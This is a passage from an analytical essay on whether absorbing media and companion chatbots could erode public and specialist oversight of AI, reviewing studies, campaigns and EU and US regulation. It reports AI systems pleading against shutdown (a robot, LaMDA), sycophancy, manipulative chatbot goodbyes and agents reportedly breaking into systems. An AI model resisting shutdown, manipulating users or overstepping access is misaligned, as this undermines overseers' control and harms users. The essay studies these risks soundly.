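This is good evidence that something about constant internet access slightly weakens attention, but it is less clear what. The block removed maps, news and work email along with entertainment, and participants slept a little more and spent more time exercising, outdoors and with other people. Someone who gave up videos but spent the evening answering email might not benefit. The experiment also tested people's attention in general, not whether they did their jobs better.

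Studies of short videos find larger differences but don't show what causes them. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (2025) combined 71 studies with 98,299 participants. People who were more involved with short videos tended to have worse attention (a correlation of −0.38) and to be worse at holding back impulses (−0.41). A correlation of −0.38 means that differences in involvement account statistically for about 14% of the variation in attention.

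In *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain*, the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2025) points out that the findings on thinking rest on only 14 of the studies, all from China. She also notes that poorer thinking was more strongly correlated with emotional attachment to the apps (−0.55) and addictive use (−0.37) than with time spent watching (−0.20). If videos damaged the mind, the damage should increase with viewing time. Brown thinks it's more likely that people with poor self-control get hooked more easily.

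Brown is right that poor self-control could cause heavy viewing, rather than the reverse. Questionnaires add another problem: a person who says they can't stop watching has already reported poor self-control, so a link between "addictive use" and poor self-control is partly true by definition. The low correlation between self-control and viewing time is weaker evidence against an effect than it looks, because people are bad at estimating how long they spend on their phones. Suppose the true correlation is −0.40, and people's estimates correlate at only 0.5 with their real viewing time. The measured correlation would then be $-0.40 \times 0.5 = -0.20$, which matches the review's result. Only experiments can settle whether viewing weakens self-control, and the one by Castelo and colleagues suggests a real but small effect.

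### Berlusconi's television

Oversight could suffer if voters lose interest in public affairs, even if most people who check AI at work stay alert. The most detailed evidence on how entertainment affects voters comes from Italy, where the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built up the commercial television network Mediaset in the 1980s. Its channels showed about ten hours of light entertainment and four hours of films a day, and almost no news until 1991. The state broadcaster, RAI, gave more than half its airtime to news and educational programmes.

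Mediaset reached some towns several years before others, partly because it took over local stations' transmitters and partly because hills blocked the signal. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, used these accidents to compare similar towns that had good and bad reception in 1985. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, a signal one standard deviation stronger raised his party's vote share by 0.85 percentage points, and the effect lasted for five elections. The researchers estimate that without the years of entertainment his coalition would have won 18 fewer of the 463 seats it contested with its main rival, assuming the rival gained whatever he lost.

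Nearly all of the effect came from two age groups that watched a lot of television. Among people who were under 10 in 1985, a stronger signal raised support for Berlusconi's party by 7.8 points. As adults, they did worse on tests of literacy and numeracy, took less interest in politics and were less active in voluntary associations. Among people who were 55 or older, support rose by 9.8 points. They had apparently grown attached to the channels and so watched Mediaset's pro-Berlusconi news once it began.

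The results for children are the strongest support for the third premise in this section, because the terrain affected which families had Mediaset and the differences lasted into adulthood. But turnout did not fall. The estimated effect was slightly positive in all six elections from 1994 to 2013, though clearly distinguishable from zero only in 2013. Looking only at turnout would therefore have missed that people who grew up with Mediaset cared less about politics and did worse on the tests.

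The case of the older viewers suggests that accidental and deliberate superstimuli are linked. By his own account, Berlusconi did not intend to enter politics until 1992 or 1993. He had built an audience for profit that later proved politically useful. A company with millions of attached chatbot users could be in a similar position when a legislature debates how to regulate it.

Researchers disagree about why Mediaset had these effects. Durante and colleagues think light entertainment replaced more demanding activities, such as reading. In *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Angelucci and De Sio (2023) instead emphasise the values and worldviews in the programmes. If they are right, two equally absorbing products could affect civic life quite differently. American research also suggests that content matters. A study cited by Durante and colleagues found that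 access to television in the 1950s slightly raised children's test scores.

### When news has to compete

In the 1970s, many Americans who had little interest in politics watched the evening news because every channel showed it at the same time. Cable television and the internet let them watch something else. Prior (2005), in *News vs. Entertainment*, used a survey of 2,358 Americans to test how this choice affected them. Respondents ranked ten kinds of programme and later reported whether they had voted in the 2002 congressional election.

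| Attitude to news | Share of people | Predicted turnout without cable or internet | Predicted turnout with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among their three favourite kinds of programme | 30% | 65% | 82% |
| Indifferent or disliked it | 53% | 69% | 64% |

If turnout stayed the same among the remaining 17%, who ranked news fourth, cable and internet access would raise total turnout by about 2 points. More choice widened the gap between people who liked news and people who didn't, but it did not make the public as a whole less active. Among people with both cable and the internet, this preference predicted political knowledge better than education did.

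Prior did not assign cable and internet access at random, and people often say they voted when they did not. But the difference remained after Prior controlled for whether each person had voted in 2000, so it probably doesn't just reflect who bought cable first. *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps* (Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen, 2021) acknowledges that other researchers dispute whether more choice widens gaps in political knowledge.

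Applied to AI, Prior's result suggests that engrossing products would affect people differently. People interested in AI policy can now follow it in more detail than ever, while those who find it dull can avoid it entirely. Specialists might therefore oversee AI better than before, but with less support from everyone else.

### Broadband, West German television and the uncensored web

*E-lections* (Falck, Gold and Heblich, 2014) studied the spread of broadband in Germany. Early broadband ran over old telephone lines and did not work for households too far from an exchange, which left some towns without it for reasons unrelated to politics. Broadband reduced turnout slightly. This fits the idea that entertainment competes with politics but doesn't establish it, because people also used broadband for work, shopping and news.

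Kern and Hainmueller (2009) found in *Opium for the Masses* that East Germans who could watch West German television were more satisfied with life in East Germany and with the communist regime than those who could not, apparently because they watched mainly for entertainment. The study used previously secret surveys from East Germany, where most people could receive West German television but those around Dresden lived in a valley that the signal did not reach.

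East Germany is perhaps the closest historical parallel to the fear about superstimuli, since pleasant programmes on West German television seem to have made people more willing to accept a system they could not control. But mass protests brought down the regime in 1989, although most of the country had been watching those programmes for years. Entertainment can reduce discontent and still fail to prevent a revolt when circumstances change.

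Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free software to bypass internet censorship. Nearly half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. The researchers then paid some students for a few months to answer quizzes about foreign news. These students kept reading foreign news after the payments ended, learned a lot from it, and changed their political views.

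The students had not known what they were missing, and temporary encouragement was enough to start a lasting habit, so a lack of interest can look permanent when it isn't. The experiment also shows that people can ignore important information even without a superstimulus to distract them. If citizens pay little attention to AI oversight, giving them reasons to care for a few months might raise their attention more than making their entertainment duller would.

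### What people lose by leaving Facebook

The argument about absorption assumes that time spent on an engaging product is time lost to public life. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested something close to this assumption by paying a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day on average, some of which people spent with friends and family and some watching television alone.

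People who left Facebook also knew less about current news, by 0.19 SD, than people who stayed. Their views on political issues became less polarised, and they felt slightly happier. In a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, some users left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Leaving reduced their political participation online but had almost no effect on turnout.

These experiments count against a simple version of the third premise. People who open an app for fun may pick up news along the way, as television viewers did in the 1970s. A chatbot could inform people too, especially if they ask it about AI. However, four to six weeks is too short to reverse effects that built up over a childhood, like those in Italy. The users who left Facebook were also still surrounded by people who had stayed, so the experiments can't show what would happen if a whole society used it less.

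How much knowledge users lose also depends on the product. Facebook mixed news with pictures of friends' children, whereas an app for romantic role-play may contain no news. Someone who spends an hour on such an app instead of Facebook could therefore end up less informed, even if both are equally absorbing.

### Users who fought for GPT-4o

Attachment could weaken oversight even in people who remain attentive and well informed. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT's main interface. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) note in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that many users complained, and that some were mourning a model they had apparently become attached to. Within days, OpenAI restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o.

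OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users campaigned again, with petitions and the slogan "keep4o", but this time the company went ahead. Attached users had delayed the removal by about six months. Even 0.1% of several hundred million people is several hundred thousand, which is enough for a loud campaign but too few to outweigh the cost of keeping an old model.

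The campaigns are evidence that users will press a developer to keep a model they like. But OpenAI was retiring an old product, not shutting down a system that had been found doing something dangerous. Many people also had practical reasons to object, such as preferring how GPT-4o wrote. Customers complain when companies discontinue other products they like, but few would defend a product that turned out to be dangerous.

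Knox and colleagues call that harder case the empathic shutdown problem. Like Hendrycks, they fear that people who care about an AI might refuse to switch it off even if they believe it is dangerous, much as some families protect a relative who has committed a crime. AI companions that are each slightly harmful could also do a lot of harm together if their users prevent anyone from withdrawing them.

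There is some experimental evidence that people are reluctant to switch off a machine that objects. Horstmann and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to switch off a small robot after talking to it. When the robot begged them not to, 13 of 43 people left it on. Many said they felt sorry for it. But they had nothing to lose by leaving it on, and some may have thought the robot's plea was part of the experiment.

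Google engineer Blake Lemoine was one of the people whose job was to test the company's chatbot LaMDA. He became convinced that it might be a person after it reportedly said that it feared being turned off. He sought a lawyer for it and made confidential information public, and Google dismissed him. His case shows that expertise does not rule out attachment. Google coped with his attachment, since his colleagues did not share his view and the company kept control of LaMDA. Whether a chatbot could deserve protection is a separate question, and concern for one is not always a mistake.

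Attachment might also affect politics. Olof-Ors and Smit argue that human-like chatbots lower the public's desire for regulation. In their view, people who think of a chatbot as a friend forget the company behind it, so a new rule feels more like interference in a relationship than a software update. Their example is the companion app Replika. After it removed erotic content in 2023, some users said their companions had been lobotomised.

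The Replika example doesn't fit the argument very well. Replika's users were angry with a company, and attached users might well want more regulation of companies that can change or delete their companions without notice. For instance, they could demand a law that forces developers to keep old models running. Such a law would be bad for oversight if it made dangerous models harder to withdraw. The greater danger is therefore that attached users will support rules that protect the AI, rather than that they will oppose all regulation.

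Attachment to an AI may plausibly weaken support for oversight, but this has not been tested. An inexpensive test would be to repeat the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which some people used a warmer chatbot for a month, and add two questions at the end. Participants would be asked whether the developer should be able to shut the model down if tests showed that it was unsafe, and whether they would sign a petition against the shutdown.

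### Would people notice?

Some writers think evidence of this kind will always come too late. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that a cultural loss of control goes unnoticed because culture shapes what people want. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting. But if AI gradually takes over making stories, choosing which ones spread, and discussing them with people, then people's preferences may change along with their culture, and they will not feel that they have lost anything.

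This is a version of the argument for gradual disempowerment, and part of it must be right. People judge their lives by standards they have learned, so someone who has never had a close human friend may not miss one. But the argument can explain any evidence, because complaints about AI would show harm, and a lack of complaints would show that people have been harmed too deeply to notice.

People noticed earlier changes of this kind as they happened. Castelo and colleagues cite a survey in which half of American smartphone users, and four in five of those under 30, worried that they used their phones too much. Young people have the least experience of life without smartphones, so on Sahoo's account they should worry least. Many participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment also restricted their own use once they had the means. The record so far suggests that people often dislike what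 absorbs them but keep using it, though AI could be different because, unlike older media, it takes part in conversations.

### If specialists do the checking

A critic could accept that entertainment makes the public less informed but doubt that this affects oversight. Nuclear plants and airliners are fairly safe even though most voters have never inspected a reactor or read an aircraft maintenance log. A few thousand specialists do nearly all the direct checking of advanced AI, and they chose the work because it interests them. Prior's findings suggest that more media choice makes such people better informed.

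The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) described how a legislature can oversee agencies without watching them closely. It can rely on "fire alarms", waiting for journalists, victims or interest groups to complain, rather than patrolling for problems itself. If oversight of AI works this way, the public can spend most of its time on entertainment, provided that somebody raises the alarm and enough people respond. The examples of East Germans in 1989 and the students in Beijing suggest that people can respond after years of apparent indifference.

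This is a strong objection to the idea that distraction among the general public would by itself end human control of AI, but it leaves two gaps. Fire-alarm oversight depends on visible harm, such as a plane crash, and works badly when harm builds up slowly and has no obvious victim. Specialists also need authority, which ultimately comes from politics. A regulator's skill will not help if a company ignores its warning and no voter cares.

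Nobody knows whether people who oversee AI use AI companions and feeds more or less than others do. They could be more resistant because they understand how the products work, or more at risk because they spend all day with AI. Since there are so few of them, surveying their habits would cost little and be more informative than another survey of teenagers.

### Concern has risen along with use

Public concern about AI has not fallen as its use has spread, though one might expect it to if using AI made people less willing to supervise it. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. The share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in the summer of 2023 to 34% in early 2025.

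These figures make it hard to argue that AI has already made the public as a whole complacent, but they can't show how using AI affects an individual's concern. Suppose that 20% of people use AI, and that 40% of users and 60% of non-users are concerned. Overall concern is 56%. If bad news then adds 10 points in both groups while use rises to 60%, overall concern rises to 58%, even if starting to use AI makes people 20 points less concerned than they would otherwise have been. To separate the effect of use from the effect of news, researchers would have to follow the same people as they start to use AI.

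Expressing concern also takes little effort. Someone can tell a pollster that AI worries them and still spend the evening with a chatbot. The fourth premise requires that people act, for example by reading an output carefully or voting for a candidate who would fund inspectors. Having used ChatGPT once is also very different from being absorbed in it, so these surveys provide little evidence about the small group who spend hours a day with an AI companion.

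### Earlier alarms

In the eighteenth century, moralists warned that novels would ruin young readers. Brown lists later warnings about other media. In 1954 a psychiatrist told a US Senate subcommittee that the more comic books a child had, the more stupid the child was. In 1990 *Time* magazine worried about six-year-old television addicts, and by 2000 *The Guardian* was warning that computers rot children's brains. Society survived these media, and several of the warnings look silly in hindsight.

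A run of false alarms is a good reason to demand better evidence for the next one, but the alarm about television was partly justified. In *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow compared American cities that got television at different times and found that it reduced turnout. The effect accounts for between a quarter and a half of the decline in turnout since the 1950s. People switched from newspapers and radio, which had covered politics more, and their political knowledge fell. Together with the Italian results, this suggests that absorbing media can do lasting, measurable damage to civic life, though far from enough to destroy it.

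The people who warned about television also wanted reforms and got some of them, such as educational programmes for children, so some earlier harms may have stayed small partly because people worried about them. If AI products resemble earlier media, they will probably make some people a little less informed and less involved. To end human oversight, they would have to be many times more powerful than television, and the evidence on chatbots and generated video does not yet show that they are.

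### Simpler ways to lose oversight

The strongest objection to the argument is that people may lose control of AI, but absorption will have little to do with it. The speed of AI systems could be enough on its own. Suppose a team can check 200 outputs a day and the system produces 1,000, so the team checks 20% of them. If the system then produces 10,000 a day, the team checks 2%, however dedicated its members are. If the system instead still produces 1,000 but the team does a tenth less work because its members are watching videos, it still checks 18%.

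Competition also pushes companies to reduce human oversight. A bank that has a person review every loan takes a day to answer, while a rival that trusts its AI answers in a minute. If customers prefer the rival, the first bank has to cut its reviews or lose business, even if its reviewers love their work.

Opacity affects reviewers' skill rather than their time, since a reviewer who reads every word can still miss a fault if nobody understands how the system reached its answer. Lahlou (2025) combines several of these causes in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*. Lahlou argues that people and institutions face more information and complexity than they can handle, so they regulate AI badly, and badly regulated AI adds to the load. Overloaded governments may also leave more decisions to the market. The argument is conceptual and offers no new data, but the problem will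 be familiar to people who review long technical reports. Less absorbing AI entertainment would not help an official who has too much to read.

Lahlou includes feeds that maximise engagement among the causes of overload, so overload and absorption partly overlap. But an overloaded official needs more staff, better summaries or simpler systems, while an absorbed one needs a reason to stop looking at the screen.

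People may also hand decisions to AI because they have concluded, after some thought, that AI decides better. Suppose that an AI makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. A human reviewer catches 5 of them, but wrongly overrules 2% of the 990 correct decisions, or about 20. The review therefore raises the total from 10 mistakes to about 25. A sensible manager would drop it, but would then lose the means of noticing if the AI later got worse or started to pursue other goals.

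In 2026, AI leaders publicly disagreed about how far such delegation should go. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

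The dispute doesn't show that anyone has given up oversight, and the parties disagree about what some of them believe. But people who work on the most advanced systems, and understand them better than almost anyone, can seriously consider handing over major decisions, and nobody has suggested that they came to this view because a chatbot or a video feed distracted them. If such a transfer happens, it may be because of an argument about who makes better decisions. In that case, keeping the public away from superstimuli would do little to stop it.

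A defender of the superstimulus claim could reply that the causes combine. People who are fond of an AI may find the case for trusting it more convincing than they should, and people who would rather be doing something else may welcome an excuse to stop checking. That is quite possible, but it makes absorption a secondary cause. In the example of the overworked team, speed cuts the share of outputs the team checks from 20% to 2%, and a love of videos then cuts it only to 1.8%.

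The explanations also make different predictions. If absorption is an important cause, reviewers who use companions or feeds heavily should miss more errors than colleagues who have the same workload but use them less, and should improve when they cut back. If speed, competition or opacity matters more, reviewers who never use these apps should be getting worse as fast as heavy users. A company that plants known errors in the material its reviewers check could compare the two groups within a few months, if enough reviewers agreed to share their screen-time records.

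## Safeguards and how well they work

The fifth premise is that adaptation, markets and law correct the problem too slowly. Whether this is true depends on how well the available safeguards work and how quickly companies and governments adopt them.

No safeguard can do much about the first premise, because nobody can redesign human responses. Changing what a system optimises targets the second premise, changing a product's design targets the third by reducing exposure, and helping reviewers do their jobs targets the fourth. Laws can push companies towards any of these changes.

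Market pressure sometimes gets a harmful product fixed faster than laws do. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to ChatGPT within days, but that flattery was easy to see. When a change raises engagement and users don't notice the harm, competition rewards the company for keeping it.

### Rewarding something other than engagement

A platform can ask some users whether they were glad to have seen an item, train a model to predict the answers, and weight that prediction heavily in its ranking. Facebook tried something similar. According to the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020), the company surveyed users about which posts were good or bad for the world and trained a model to find and demote the bad ones. People saw fewer of these posts but opened Facebook less often. The company then chose a weaker version that did not reduce visits.

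The new objective worked as intended, but the company still judged the result by engagement, so it weakened the objective. Any change of objective can fail this way unless the people who approve it are willing to accept less use. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, protecting users' original tastes reduced engagement by about 30%.

A company could instead aim for users who are still satisfied a year later. This would catch tricks that work briefly and then drive people away, such as an AI companion's needy goodbyes. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people return to a feed whether it gives them a lot of value or almost none, so retention reveals only products bad enough to make people quit. Surveys miss harms that people haven't noticed, such as the false beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' data.

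Bridging-based ranking promotes items that appeal to people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write and rate corrections to posts. The system models each rating roughly as

$$\text{rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $f_u f_n$ is the part that comes from the rater and the note sharing a viewpoint. What remains, $i_n$, is the note's appeal across viewpoints, and X shows notes for which it is high.

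Suppose that 90 left-wing and 10 right-wing people rate two notes from 0 to 1. The left gives one note 0.9 and the right gives it 0.1, while both sides give the other note 0.6. A simple average ranks the partisan note first, with a score of 0.82. If both sides count equally, the partisan note scores 0.5 and the other note ranks first.

Bridging could make a feed less hostile, but it does little about absorption. A video of a puppy being rescued pleases both sides and may be just as hard to stop watching as an insulting one. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) also aimed to reduce hostility rather than use. When they moved hostile political posts down X users' feeds for ten days, people felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale.

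### Written rules for chatbots

A developer can also tell its chatbot not to foster dependence. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses in training, tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance. The document allows reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who uses a tool to write code may not want to learn programming. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping them find other support too.

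The constitution also tells Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI, so it addresses both parts of the concern about superstimuli. Few other safeguards do.

A written rule depends on the training that applies it, and that training may work against the rule if raters or users reward warmth and flattery. The standard of reflection is also hard to apply, because a chatbot can rarely tell what a stranger would endorse after thinking it over. The rule also binds only one company, so users who want a clingier chatbot can find one elsewhere.

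Anthropic could test the rule by repeating Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial with two versions of a model, one trained on these passages and one not. The trial suggests that such a rule could reduce attachment without making a chatbot less helpful. Making chatbots less human-like may therefore be one of the design changes with fewer drawbacks, at least for products that people use for work, though companion apps would lose the human-likeness they sell.

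### Limits, breaks and autoplay

Time limits that people set for themselves are among the safeguards with the best evidence. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, limits that users usually couldn't override immediately cut use by 16%.

Limits that people can dismiss are much less effective. TikTok introduced a 60-minute limit for teenagers, who could continue by entering a passcode. In a test of the limit, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents from a lawsuit by Kentucky that NPR reported on in 2024.

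In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner and colleagues (2025) found that turning off autoplay shortened viewing sessions and reduced daily viewing among 76 American Netflix users. The study was small, and turning off autoplay may have a different effect on feeds of thirty-second clips.

Turning autoplay off by default does more than offering a switch to turn it off. Suppose autoplay adds 10 minutes of use a day and 90% of people never change their settings. Offering a switch reduces average use by 1 minute a day, while turning autoplay off by default reduces it by 9. The 90% is invented, but about three-quarters of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using the default feed.

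All these measures can fail if people switch to another app. They also don't change how an app ranks videos, so a company can try to recover the lost viewing time by showing more gripping ones.

### A reminder that kept people awake

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a spring 2022 campaign that was meant to reduce use of one of China's largest short-video platforms but increased it. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

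The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. If they opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder videos. The bonus stopped once a user received one, so the campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a typical user's daily feed. The researchers compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 others.

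During the campaign week, 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. The campaign group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall, which is a little over two minutes for someone who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app. Overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign ended, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

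Luo and colleagues think the campaign corrected an error in the recommender. The system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrities, and because it rarely showed them celebrity videos, it collected too little data to correct the estimate. The bonus made it show them one. Users watched, the system updated its estimate of their tastes, and it kept showing them related videos after the bonus ended.

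Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in the feeds rose by 3.9% and that of celebrity entertainment by 0.6%, while current affairs fell by 1.3% and books by 2.4%. Categories that fans of celebrity videos already watched tended to gain most. These shifts were tiny. Current affairs made up only 0.61% of the feed, so a typical user would have seen about one fewer current affairs video a month.

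The evidence for the increase in use is strong because the platform assigned users at random, but the explanation is less certain. The researchers used changes in the feeds to infer what the recommender had learned. But people who stay up later may also watch more gaming and less news, which would change their feeds even if the recommender had learned nothing about celebrities. The effect is also surprisingly large for one short video. If the reminders caused all of it, they nearly doubled night use among the people who saw one because of the campaign.

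Whatever the mechanism, a safeguard placed as content in an engagement-optimised feed can itself become engaging. A lock or a pop-up outside the feed would be less likely to do so. The experiment also shows why a platform should judge a safeguard by total use over the following months, because the campaign would have seemed successful if judged only by how many people saw the sleep reminders.

### The European cases against TikTok

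The European Commission is trying to use the law to make TikTok change its design. It opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act on 19 February 2024, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings.

| Date | Subject | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks (including at night) and adapt the recommender |
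| 24 July | Public accounts of users under 18 | Show minors' posts by default only to people they have accepted, and stop recommending them in the main feed |
| 6 November | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image | Base recommendations on what users say they want, not on signals such as viewing time |

The February and November findings are based on very large platforms' duties to assess the risks their design creates (Article 34 of the Act) and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Article 35). *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), summarises the July findings, which concern the safety of children's accounts. In those findings, the Commission relies on its guidelines for protecting minors, which explain what Article 28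 requires.

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok ignored important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools. The finding about the tools fits the result of TikTok's own test.

The November findings come closest to the second premise. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials described the findings as EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos that were legal and allowed by TikTok's rules. They concluded that such videos were harmful when shown repeatedly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

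One of TikTok's own safeguards was a system that breaks up runs of similar videos. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok supported its risk rating partly with figures on removed videos. Those figures can't show whether the system works, because it deals with videos that TikTok leaves up. TikTok also reported how many people used its user tools, but not what difference the tools made.

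TikTok may have better evidence internally. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to the report, the company withheld from a control group of about 10% of users changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who later took his own life. Using a control group is the best way to learn whether a safeguard works, but outsiders can't learn from it unless the company shares the results.

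TikTok rejects the findings. It called the February findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). It called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed*). All three sets of findings remain preliminary. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission has yet to decide whether the company broke the law, what it must change and whether to fine it. A fine could reach 6% of annual worldwide revenue.

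### An off switch for addictive features

The Commission has also proposed two laws. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would also cover adults.

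Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and certain interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Companies would mostly have to let users switch them off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that these features stay off unless users opt in.

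Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies make the choice tedious and then blame the law. The worry is reasonable because few people change their settings. Turning safeguards on by default would leave users just as free to choose and would probably be far more effective.

Other parts of the proposal may matter more for chatbots. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A company could therefore break the rules by manipulating people into staying, even if they never buy anything. The ban might well cover a companion chatbot that responds to a goodbye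 by writing that it grabs the user's arm, though a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's words count as part of an interface.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the rules would apply only 12 months after the Act enters into force. If negotiations take two years, the rules will apply in late 2029, about six years after the Parliament called for legislation on addictive design in December 2023.

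The fifth premise is right that law is slower than product design. Companies can change a feed in days, and Kirk and colleagues found that new chatbots became noticeably more relationship-seeking every year. The TikTok case has run for almost three years without a final decision, though later cases may go faster because investigators spent two and a half of those years building their testing tools. The delay would be disastrous only if the harm to oversight grew as fast as the products change, and so far nobody has measured such harm.

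### Laws and lawsuits on chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

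An earlier version of the bill also required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed this requirement, the one that dealt most directly with engagement optimisation, before passing the bill. The only remaining measure to limit use is a reminder every three hours, which a teenager can dismiss as easily as TikTok's limit.

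China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI. The draft told providers not to design services with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence. Services had to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Emotional companions had to offer an easy way to leave and could not obstruct users who wanted to go, which would rule out the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Providers also had to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene in extreme cases.

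Those assessments could catch a problem early, but they require the company to track how attached and distressed each user is. The same information would help a less scrupulous company keep people talking.

US states are also going to court. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. The courts have not yet decided whether the company is liable. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose documents, as Kentucky's did with TikTok,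 but it usually comes after the harm.

California's own suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is more relevant to oversight, though it does not concern products that absorb people's attention. According to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state blames inadequate safeguards for a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

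The rest of these laws and suits protect children, health, time or money. SB 243's break reminders apply only to known minors, so they don't reach people who review AI systems for work. The Digital Fairness Act could help a distracted reviewer, but only if she found and used the switch. Any benefit to oversight would be a side effect, and nobody is measuring it.

### Autonomy, free expression and paternalism

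In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom to prevent harm to others, but not for that person's own good. On this view, an adult is entitled to spend every evening with a chatbot, even if a regulator thinks the time is wasted. If a well-meant rule takes away a housebound person's chatbot companion, that person may have nothing to replace it.

The objection is stronger against bans than against tools that people choose. Most participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment set limits for themselves, and helping people do what they already want hardly overrides them. Defaults fall in between. Somebody has to choose one, and a company that turns autoplay on has also made a choice for its users. But a default set by law still takes time and attention to undo, and some people will never restore a feature they would have enjoyed.

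If absorption in AI superstimuli weakened oversight, it would harm other people too, and Mill's harm principle would allow restrictions. But almost any pastime makes people a little less attentive to public affairs, so if a remote effect on oversight were enough, a government could also restrict novels and football. A restriction on the whole public would need far better evidence than exists now.

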